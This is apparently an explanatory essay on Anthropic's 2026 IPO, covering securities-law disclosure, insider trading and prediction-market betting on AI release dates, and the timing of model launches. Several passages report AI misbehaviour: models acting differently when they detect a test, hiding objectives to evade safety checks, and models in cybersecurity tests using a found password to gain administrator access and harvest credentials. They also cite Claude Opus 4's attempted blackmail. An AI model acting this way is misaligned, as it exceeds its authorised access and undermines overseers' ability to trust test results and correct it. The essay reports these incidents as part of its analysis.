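Anthropic's offering took about five and a half months from the first notice to the first trade, and some details became public despite the quiet period. By late September, Reuters had seen a draft prospectus with 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). In mid-October, newspapers reported the company's third-quarter revenue, which it had shared with investors, any of whom could have passed on the figure without the company's approval.

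Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October. SEC staff expect a company that files confidentially at first to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts its investor roadshow. Anthropic set its price range 15 days later, on 10 November, seeking about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, covers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

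During this period, and no later than 12 November, Anthropic launched two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and published a system card. Whether the launch was ordinary business depends mostly on how closely it resembled earlier ones. Anthropic had released several models in the preceding months, has published system cards for years, and writes its launch posts for developers and other customers. In these respects, the launch fits Rule 169 well.

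The ban on forecasts is harder to satisfy. System cards often discuss what future models may be able to do, and a lab can't count on Rule 169 to protect such predictions. This doesn't make the card illegal, but the lab would have to argue that the card wasn't an offer. An essay by the chief executive about how AI will transform the economy would be riskier, because it is mostly prediction and interests investors as much as customers. If a lab decided that a launch post was a written offer, it would have to file the post, which would appear in the SEC's public database under the label FWP.

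Anthropic used the Mythos 5.2 card to publish an awkward number about its newest product while it was asking investors for tens of billions of dollars. The card reports how often the model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this happened in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises the card, though, for giving little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

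Outside criticism also continued. On 20 October, six days before the public filing, the testing organisation METR published its review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts. The reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions.

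Material information that a lab releases through its usual channels must also go into its prospectus, because the law judges the registration statement as it stands on the day it takes effect. A lab therefore has a reason to update its statements about AI as well as its accounts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added in a first amendment on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models improve. A statement that AI may soon greatly speed up a lab's research is a major capability announcement, and Anthropic made this one in a warning to investors.

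### Why a prospectus lists so many risks

Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter about registration statements than Rule 10b-5 is about other company statements. If a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out something the company had to include, buyers can generally recover losses without showing that anyone meant to mislead them or that they read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to search thoroughly for risks.

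Leaving out a warning can cost a company much more than adding one. If an omission creates even a 1% chance of a $5 billion claim, the expected cost is $50 million, far more than lawyers charge for another page. Specific warnings also help a company defend its forecasts in court, which matters because the statutory protection for forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering. To discourage very long lists, the SEC has since 2020 required companies with more than 15 pages of risks to add a summary of at most two pages, but few companies seem deterred.

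A long risk section is therefore weak evidence that a company is worried. Descriptions of past events are better evidence, because a company can be liable if it gets them wrong. It can also be liable if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, as investors alleged in the Google+ case. Anthropic seems to have worded its filing with this in mind. It told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

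Candour also carries legal risk. Before the filing, a commentary in The State of AI argued that if Anthropic described the dangers as frankly as its staff do, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile politicians a signed admission, but that if it played them down, it would contradict what its own alignment researchers had already said in public.

### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The next longest technology filing in Mills's comparison, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, had 50,400.

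Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's own models misbehaving. The company told investors that advanced AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because their goals differ from what people intended or because they try to preserve themselves. It also said that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers want, could weaken that research or introduce flaws into the training of its successors.

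Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This gives investors slightly less reason to rely on any reassuring test result. The 43% figure in the Mythos 5.2 system card, published about two weeks later, gives a rough idea of the problem. If a model often acts differently because it thinks someone is testing it, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

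Other passages describe actual incidents. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. By Anthropic's account, there was no sign that the models had aims other than completing the tests, or that they were trying to escape oversight.

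Anthropic's filing also disclosed an ordinary business setback, a delay of more than a month in training a new model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic could probably have kept the delay private if it had not been selling shares to the public.

The political warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusual because they concern the company's opinions. Anthropic said its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences include investigations and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic didn't name President Trump, although he had attacked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on social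 media in September. It told investors it expected to continue its political advocacy.

Much of what the filing covers was already public, including the attempted blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the company's legal dispute with the Pentagon. The prospectus brought these facts together in a document for which the company and its directors are legally responsible.

### Calls to pause or block the offering

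In mid-October Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, whose office helps manage the city's pension funds, wrote to Anthropic asking it to "pause" the offering. He cited the company's own "unusually direct public statements" that AI may be advancing faster than society can understand and control it. A lab that expected its warnings to be used against its share sale would have less reason to make them.

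A week later, Matt Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration, argued in *Block the IPO* (2026) that the SEC should block the sale because investors couldn't trust the company's financial figures. He objected mainly to the run rate, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic announced a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025, but a court filing later showed revenue of about $5 billion for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

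The two figures are consistent. A run rate of $9 billion means about $750 million a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, or about $460 million a month, and it was growing very fast. But a reader who took the $9 billion for a year's sales would have been badly misled. Private labs also don't have to calculate run rates in the same way. Scherer notes that Anthropic counts the full amount of some sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

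He also distrusted reports that Anthropic had made a profit "on an adjusted basis" in the third quarter of 2026. The amendment of 2 November partly supports him. It shows an operating loss of $567 million, though its revenue figure of $16.96 billion is close to the $16.8 billion in the press reports. If Anthropic left a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations out of the adjusted figure, that would explain most of the gap between the loss and the reported profit.

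Scherer's other evidence was weaker. He cited a loss of $81 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation, according to The Register (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.

Levine's objection had little legal basis. The SEC can hold up a registration statement that is misleading or incomplete, but it can't reject an offering because the product is dangerous or the shares look like a bad investment. Scherer's complaint was closer to the SEC's job, but most of it concerned figures that had reached the press while Anthropic was private, and the offering itself forced the company to publish proper accounts. The quiet period made it risky for Anthropic to answer either critic at length, because a detailed public defence of its finances in October could have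 counted as an offer.

### Did the prospectus understate the danger?

Many reporters treated Anthropic's filing as an extraordinary confession, but the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed the company for years, thought it played the danger down "quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and understated how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. He thought it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal company.

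The wording supports his point about the passive voice. The key sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and doesn't give the company's own view. Amodei has been much more direct, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. An investor who read only the prospectus would not learn that the company's chief executive held this view.

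Lawyers have an innocent reason to prefer the vaguer sentence. A company that is strictly liable for errors will choose the claim it can prove, and it can prove that people have raised concerns, but nobody can show that a 20% chance of extinction is the right estimate. Mowshowitz himself rejected some people's suspicion that Anthropic was hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October version of the filing. He pointed out that the company had had only 26 days to prepare them and correctly predicted that they would appear in the next amendment.

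Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objected that Anthropic's prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to the company. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that the risk section mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills among people who depend on AI. He proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone other than investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh the interests of the people it affects, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served them.

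This is really a criticism of securities law, which requires companies to disclose only what could make their shares a bad investment. A separate statement on harm would fill a gap, but it would be hard to decide what belongs in it. Chakravorti's examples include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, a Polish doctor who lost skills through relying on an algorithm, and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content. None of them involved Claude. A company would have to separate the harm its own products cause from the harm AI causes in general, and often nobody has the data to do that. Without strict liability or an outside audit, a lab could also fill the statement with examples of its good intentions.

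Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Any new duty to describe public harms would add to that legal risk, so labs would probably resist it or respond in very general terms.

### After the first trade

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had set. Trading began at $111.50 on 19 November (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*), but within four trading days the price was below $83. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the prices for 24 November, and *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives the peak.

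| | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% |
| Peak | $115 | +39% |
| First day's close | about $97 | +17% |
| Low on 24 November | $75.61 | −9% |
| Close on 24 November | $81.91 | −1% |

Inquisitr reported that the cause of the fall on 24 November was not immediately clear. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called it "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were still working out what the company was worth. The fall is therefore not evidence of how Anthropic's shares respond to its announcements.

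Section 11 counts only losses below the offer price, which was $83. Someone who bought at $111.50 and still held the share at the close on 24 November had lost $29.59, but if they sued when the share was at that closing price, they could recover at most $83 − $81.91 = $1.09. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Faisal, which is about 980 million shares at $83. The recoverable loss on all of them is about $1.1 billion, and at the day's low it would have been about $7.2 billion. Buyers would first have to find a material error or omission in the registration statement, and Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something other than the error or omission had caused the fall.

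Many buyers may not be able to sue under Section 11. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Section 11 covers only shares sold under the registration statement in question. People who bought in the offering can easily show that theirs were. But Anthropic let employees sell some of their own shares from the first day, so shares from both sources were soon trading together, and someone who bought on the exchange would struggle to prove where theirs came from.

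## Who could trade on advance knowledge of a release?

Many Anthropic employees own shares and know what the company will release next. People at other organisations also know about releases in advance, because a lab needs outside help to test and launch a model.

| Who knows early | What they tend to know | What usually obliges them to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Date, test scores, price | Employment contract and company policies |
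| Cloud companies that will host the model | Date, price, expected demand | Commercial contract |
| Launch customers, who try the model early and often supply a quote | What it does well in their business | Confidentiality agreement |
| Outside safety testers | Abilities and faults, sometimes of an unfinished version | Testing agreement |
| Government evaluators | Much the same as outside testers | Civil service rules and an agreement with the lab |
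| Journalists | The text of the announcement and the hour | Embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time |

Some outside organizations get access to models before release. METR had early access to GPT-4.5, and in 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester may know what a model can do but not when it will be released, while a cloud engineer may know the date and little else. Someone trading shares mainly needs to know the model's abilities and price, but the date alone is enough to bet on when the model will come out.

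### When trading on a secret is illegal

No US statute defines insider trading. Courts derived the ban from the anti-fraud Rule 10b-5, so trading on a secret is generally illegal only if the trader breaches a duty to someone. An executive who trades their own company's shares on inside information breaches a duty to its shareholders. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1997, people who trade on information entrusted to them deceive whoever entrusted it. In that case, a lawyer named James O'Hagan bought securities in the food company Pillsbury while his law firm was advising a company that planned to bid for it. He had no duty to Pillsbury, but he had deceived his firm and its client.

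Under US law, a friend who trades on an insider's tip can also be liable, if the insider gave the tip for some personal benefit and the friend knew or should have known that giving it was a breach of duty. A stranger who overhears two engineers on a train usually isn't liable. The EU's ban is wider and covers anyone who trades on information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information.

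Outside testers and customers usually owe a duty because they have signed an agreement, but a promise to keep information secret may not include a promise not to trade on it. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed an SEC case against the investor Mark Cuban on that ground. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared him in 2013. A lab can avoid this argument by including a trading ban in its agreements.

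Journalists owe a duty to their employers. In the 1980s a Wall Street Journal columnist, R. Foster Winans, told stockbrokers what his column would contain before it appeared. The Supreme Court split evenly over whether this was securities fraud, but unanimously upheld his convictions for mail and wire fraud, because the column's schedule and contents were the newspaper's property. A lab could similarly claim that the date and contents of a launch are its property.

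### Trading in another company's shares

AI announcements have mostly moved the shares of companies other than the lab, and the law on insider trading is least settled for those shares. The leading case involves Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug maker Medivation. On 18 August 2016, Medivation's chief executive emailed him that Pfizer wanted to buy the company that weekend, and gave the price. According to the law firm O'Melveny, Panuwat began buying call options in Incyte, another mid-sized cancer drug company, seven minutes later. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value can multiply when the share price rises.

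Incyte had no part in the deal, but its shares rose about 8% on the news as investors looked for the next takeover target. Panuwat made $107,066, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023). The SEC sued him in the first case of what lawyers call "shadow trading". A jury found him liable in 2024 after deliberating for a little more than two hours. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* records that the judge refused a new trial and fined him $321,000. The fine was three times his profit, the legal maximum.

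The SEC had to show that the news about Medivation was material to Incyte, and the trial court accepted this because the two companies shared a small niche of the drug industry. The SEC also had to show that Panuwat owed a duty not to use the news. The law firm Proskauer lists three sources for that duty: a company policy against trading on inside information that extended to competitors' shares, a confidentiality agreement, and the general duty of an employee entrusted with an employer's secret.

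Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that Medivation's policy permitted the trades and that the SEC had not proved any duty concerning Incyte. The three judges who heard the case on 11 June 2026 were sceptical of both sides, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026) reported that the policy's wording might decide the case. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, as The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* explains. The ruling will bind federal trial courts in California, where the SEC would most naturally sue staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, since all four are headquartered there.

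Suppose that an engineer at one of these labs owns $100,000 of shares in a company that sells security software. She knows that the lab will launch a competing tool tomorrow, so she sells all her shares today. The price then falls 25%, about as much as JFrog's did in February 2026, and she has avoided a loss of $25,000. If the Panuwat verdict stands, the SEC would have a plausible case against her, but it would have to prove several things:

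- **The launch was still secret.** If the press had already reported the tool in detail, she was trading on public news.
- **The launch was material to the software company.** A court would judge this by what she knew when she sold. The later fall would help the SEC, but she could point out that analysts at Barclays saw no competition between Anthropic's real tool and the companies they covered.
- **She owed a duty not to use the information.** A policy that plainly covers other companies' shares would make this much easier to prove.
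- **She acted deliberately or recklessly.** The SEC might not have to prove that she knew her employer forbade the sale. The trial judge in Panuwat's case thought such a requirement would "largely defeat the purpose" of the duty, according to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*.

If she lost the case, the court could make her repay the $25,000 and fine her up to $75,000 more. She would have a good defence if she had arranged the sale in a written plan before she learned of the launch.

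Her position is worse than Panuwat's in one respect, because a rival product can take a company's customers, whereas Medivation's sale changed what investors would pay for Incyte but not Incyte's business. The SEC's case would be much weaker if she had sold shares in an outsourcing company the day before a general-purpose model came out. Borri and colleagues found that even the most AI-sensitive shares beat the least sensitive by only about 0.9% after a typical frontier release, so both she and a jury would struggle to tell that the news was important.

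### Betting on release dates

On a prediction market, a trader can bet on the release itself. A contract typically pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. At that price, someone who knows that a model will come out before the contract's deadline could buy 10,000 contracts for $3,000 and collect $10,000. Someone trading shares on the same information would also have to guess how investors would react.

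The payout depends on the contract's wording. One contract on Google's Gemini 3.0 attracted about $6 million of trading in late 2025. Its terms, as listed by the data site Struct, required the model to be open to the general public. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted, but a closed beta did not. Another contract listed by Struct paid out if a Gemini 3 model scored at least 1500 by the end of 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. People who run a leaderboard may know a score before the public does, so they are potential insiders too.

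Even an insider can lose a bet if its wording is unclear. In November 2025 the prediction market Polymarket opened its US platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as the launch they had bet more than $59 million on. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the dispute went to a vote on a blockchain.

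In one of several reported cases involving AI labs, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* doubted that anything improper had happened, because few people would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars.

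That argument has since weakened. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee who, it found, had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays a report by WIRED, mentions 77 suspicious positions that outside analysts had flagged. OpenAI has not named the employee, and nothing public connects the dismissal to the GPT-5.2 bets. Some people evidently do risk their jobs for small sums. A video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast lost his job after trading about $4,000 on contracts about the channel. The exchange, Kalshi, suspended him for two years and fined him $20,000, according to Fortune (2026).

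An account called AlphaRaccoon made over $150,000 by betting on when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a post by Dubach on a personal blog. The account then won about $1.2 million on contracts about Google's Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches. Prosecutors have since charged a Google engineer over the search bets but not the Gemini bets, and nobody has shown publicly that he knew the launch date.

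### What regulators and prosecutors did in 2026

In April, federal prosecutors charged a US soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an operation he had helped plan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. On 27 May, they charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million after looking at confidential data in an internal tool. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2026), which regulates futures and similar contracts, also filed a civil case against him. Spagnuolo's was the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a listed company, according to Debevoise's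 *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

The CFTC relied on its Rule 180.1, which it modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove explains that this rule also requires a breach of an existing duty, so a trader who works out a release date from public clues does not break it. Government evaluators face an additional risk. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) describes a charge against Van Dyke under a law that bars federal employees from using nonpublic government information to trade such contracts.

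In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes WIRED's account of their three main arguments, all of which matter to lab employees.

They argue that the contracts were ordinary bets, not swaps, a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. The legal definition of a swap includes contracts on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Van Dyke raised the same issue, and prosecutors called the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026). In October a judge was still weighing whether his bet could be insider trading at all (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026). As of early December he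 was awaiting trial and the swap question was still undecided (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). A major model release has clearer commercial consequences than a list of popular searches, so prosecutors could more easily argue that a release-date contract is a swap.

The defence lawyers also say that US law doesn't apply to an Italian citizen who lived in Zurich and used a platform that bans US customers. According to an article in Law360, cases like this are likely to clarify how far the CFTC's powers extend abroad. If the defence wins on this point, lab employees outside the United States will have less to fear from US prosecutors, though they could still lose their jobs.

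Finally, the defence says the search data had no commercial value to Google, which matters because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. Prosecutors say Google profits from controlling when the list appears. A lab could say the same about a model launch, and could add that rivals could use the date to plan their own launches. The wire fraud charge could survive even if the commodities charge fails, because it doesn't require the contract to be a swap.

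Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insiders because their trades make prices more accurate, but insiders' winnings come from other traders. Insiders may also be able to influence the event. For example, an engineer who has bet on a release by Friday has a reason to say the model is ready before it is.

### What a price rise before a release shows

A price move before an announcement is weak evidence of insider trading, because labs leave many public clues. They test models anonymously on public leaderboards, executives post hints, and users find references to new models in an app's code. In 2024, for example, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena under another name before announcing it.

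Prices would rise before releases even if nobody had inside information. Suppose that a release contract stands at 50 cents. Then a public clue appears, which is equally likely to raise the price to 80 cents or lower it to 20, and both prices are accurate. A release follows 80% of the encouraging clues and 20% of the discouraging ones, so among releases that do happen, 80% came after a rise. The average price just before those releases is

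0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 cents

A researcher who looked only at completed releases would miss the contracts that rose and then paid nothing. They would find an average rise of 18 cents and might blame insiders.

Winning accounts can also mislead, because some win by chance. If 1,000 people each guess the outcomes of ten even-odds contracts, on average about one will get all ten right. A new account that bets heavily against the odds shortly before an announcement would be stronger evidence of insider trading, and a log showing that its owner had just opened the relevant file would be the strongest. Bond yields that begin to fall two or three weeks before releases are much weaker evidence. Steady prices don't rule out insider trading, because small trades barely move a large market.

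Nearly all the publicly reported suspicions of trading on advance knowledge of AI releases concern prediction markets, but this may be because outsiders can see those trades more easily. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, and its users spotted AlphaRaccoon. Brokers and regulators can see who made a share trade, but the public cannot.

### Did DeepSeek's parent fund profit from Nvidia's fall?

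DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. When Nvidia's stock fell 17% in a day in January 2025, the investor Bill Ackman asked publicly whether the fund had bet on the fall, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The available evidence makes a large bet by High-Flyer against Nvidia less likely. High-Flyer trades mainly in Chinese shares. In 2024 it said it would wind down products that bet on both rises and falls and focus on funds that only bet on rises, according to The Edge Singapore. Its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, according to The Edge Singapore's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), but similar Chinese funds also had an excellent year. Even if High-Flyer had bet a tenth of its assets against Nvidia's shares, the crash would have added only 1.7 percentage points to its return, though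 options could have paid more. Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*, a weaker source, reports that nearly half of the funds' allocations in 2026 went to chip companies and their suppliers, which suggests a bet on rising demand.

None of this covers private accounts or affiliates abroad, and US rules don't require short sellers to identify themselves publicly, so outsiders can't rule out the trade. Anyone could have legally made the same bet, because DeepSeek had published its training cost in December 2024 and released R1 a week before the crash.

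A profit would not by itself have been insider trading under US law. A company that trades another company's shares based on its own plans normally isn't deceiving anyone who entrusted it with confidential information. Investors who publish critical research on a company routinely bet against its shares first. Trading ahead of an announcement would be illegal if the announcement were false or part of a scheme to manipulate the price. The DeepSeek rumour therefore exposed a gap in the law that could let a lab not regulated as an investment fund profit from its own announcements by trading other companies' shares.

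### Safeguards

Listed companies commonly ban staff from trading the company's own shares during blackout periods, such as the weeks before earnings reports. A lab can add a blackout before a major release. It is harder to stop staff from using advance knowledge to trade other companies' shares, because every employee could infer what was coming from a sudden ban on trading JFrog. Banks keep a secret watch list for this purpose. Staff may trade shares of the companies on it, but compliance officers check those trades. A lab could also ban staff from trading individual software and chip shares, which would be simpler but would restrict people who know nothing useful.

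Rules on prediction markets are newer. OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain in these markets. Google called an engineer's alleged bets "a serious breach of our policies", but also said the tool was open to all employees, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). Debevoise advises companies to name prediction markets in their trading policies, define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches, and log who opens sensitive files. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* extends the advice to private companies, which would include OpenAI.

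Labs rarely publish their agreements with testers, launch customers and journalists, so outsiders can't tell how many of them ban trading. Every additional tester could leak, which gives a lab a respectable reason to invite fewer testers or give them less time. A clause that bans trading would reduce the risk with almost no effect on the testing.

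## Do labs time their releases for effect?

People who bet on release dates are trying to predict a decision by a lab's managers. The managers can't launch a model before it is ready, but once it is nearly ready they can usually move the date by a few days or weeks. They could use that freedom to answer a rival, to impress investors before raising money, or to announce a capability before customers can try it. Economic theory gives some reason to expect such timing, because companies about to issue shares gain most from publishing good news early. But labs now release models so often that many launches will fall close to a rival's launch or a filing, whatever the managers intend.

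### Eleven months of releases

The table below lists the larger general-purpose models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It leaves out cheaper lines, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Flash, and models that were only ever available to selected organisations. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and Google's record of model launches (2026). "Earnings season" means the four weeks starting on the 15th of each January, April, July and October, when most large US companies report their results.

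| Date | Release | Days since a rival's last release | Financial calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | – | – |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 6 | – |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 17 | – |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 0 | Earnings season |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 | – |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 14 | – |
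| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 42 | Earnings season |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 | Earnings season |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 35 | Anthropic funding round in late May; its notice of a confidential filing four days later |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 | Eight days after Anthropic's notice; OpenAI filed at about the same time |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 30 | – |
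| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 15 | Earnings season |
| 1 Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 54 | – |
| 3 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | – |
| 22 Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 19 | – |
| 29 Sept 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | – |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 14 | 13 days before Anthropic's public filing |

A release date can be hard to pin down because developers sometimes get access later. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February but didn't offer it through its API until 24 February. The GPT-5.5 date used here comes from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a comparison of several models. It is one day earlier than the date in OpenAI's log, which is when developers got access.

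### How often would releases coincide by chance?

If releases fall at random, the chance that a given seven-day window contains at least one is

1 − exp(−7 × n / d)

where n is the number of releases in a period of d days. Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields listed 30 release dates in the 1,127 days from 30 November 2022 to the end of 2025. That gives 7 × 30 / 1,127 = 0.186 expected releases per window, and a 17% chance of at least one. The chance has risen since, because releases have become more frequent.

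| List of releases | Number | Days | Chance of at least one in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi, whole period | 30 | 1,127 | 17% |
| Andrews and Farboodi, 2025 only | 16 | 365 | 26% |
| Larger models, 1 January to 13 October 2026 | 15 | 286 | 31% |
| The same, plus Sonnet and Flash models | 22 | 286 | 42% |

The lists aren't identical, since Andrews and Farboodi also counted xAI's models. But an important American release came within a week after about a third of events in 2026, or close to half with a looser definition of important. Small models add more coincidences. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its registration statement, OpenAI released the low-cost GPT-6.1 Terra, according to OpenAI's *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), the Norwegian edition of its release notes.

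A more direct test is to count how often rivals launched close together. If two labs each picked a date at random from the 330 days the table covers, their launches would be within seven days of each other about 4.5% of the time, because 15 of the 330 days are that close to any given date, counting the date itself. Of the table's 101 pairs of releases from different labs, five were that close, and chance alone should produce about 101 × 0.045 = 4.5.

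Releases also fell in earnings season about as often as expected by chance. The season covered 84 of the 330 days, which would put about 4.6 of the 18 releases in it, and five came then. Of the three labs, only Google had a parent that reported quarterly results throughout the period, and none of its three releases in the table came during earnings season.

Labs do choose the day of the week. Sixteen of the 18 releases were on a Tuesday or a Thursday, probably because a midweek launch reaches more customers and reporters. This makes same-day launches more likely. The period had about 94 Tuesdays and Thursdays, so if labs used only those days, about one of the 101 pairs would fall on the same day by chance.

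These tests could easily miss two or three deliberately timed launches, because the table would have needed at least nine close pairs before chance became an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 4%). Some labs might also wait for a quiet week so that a rival doesn't overshadow them, which would offset the effect of others deliberately launching close to a rival. The counts rule out a strong general habit of launching within a week of a rival, but they provide little evidence about whether any single launch was timed.

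### Answering a rival

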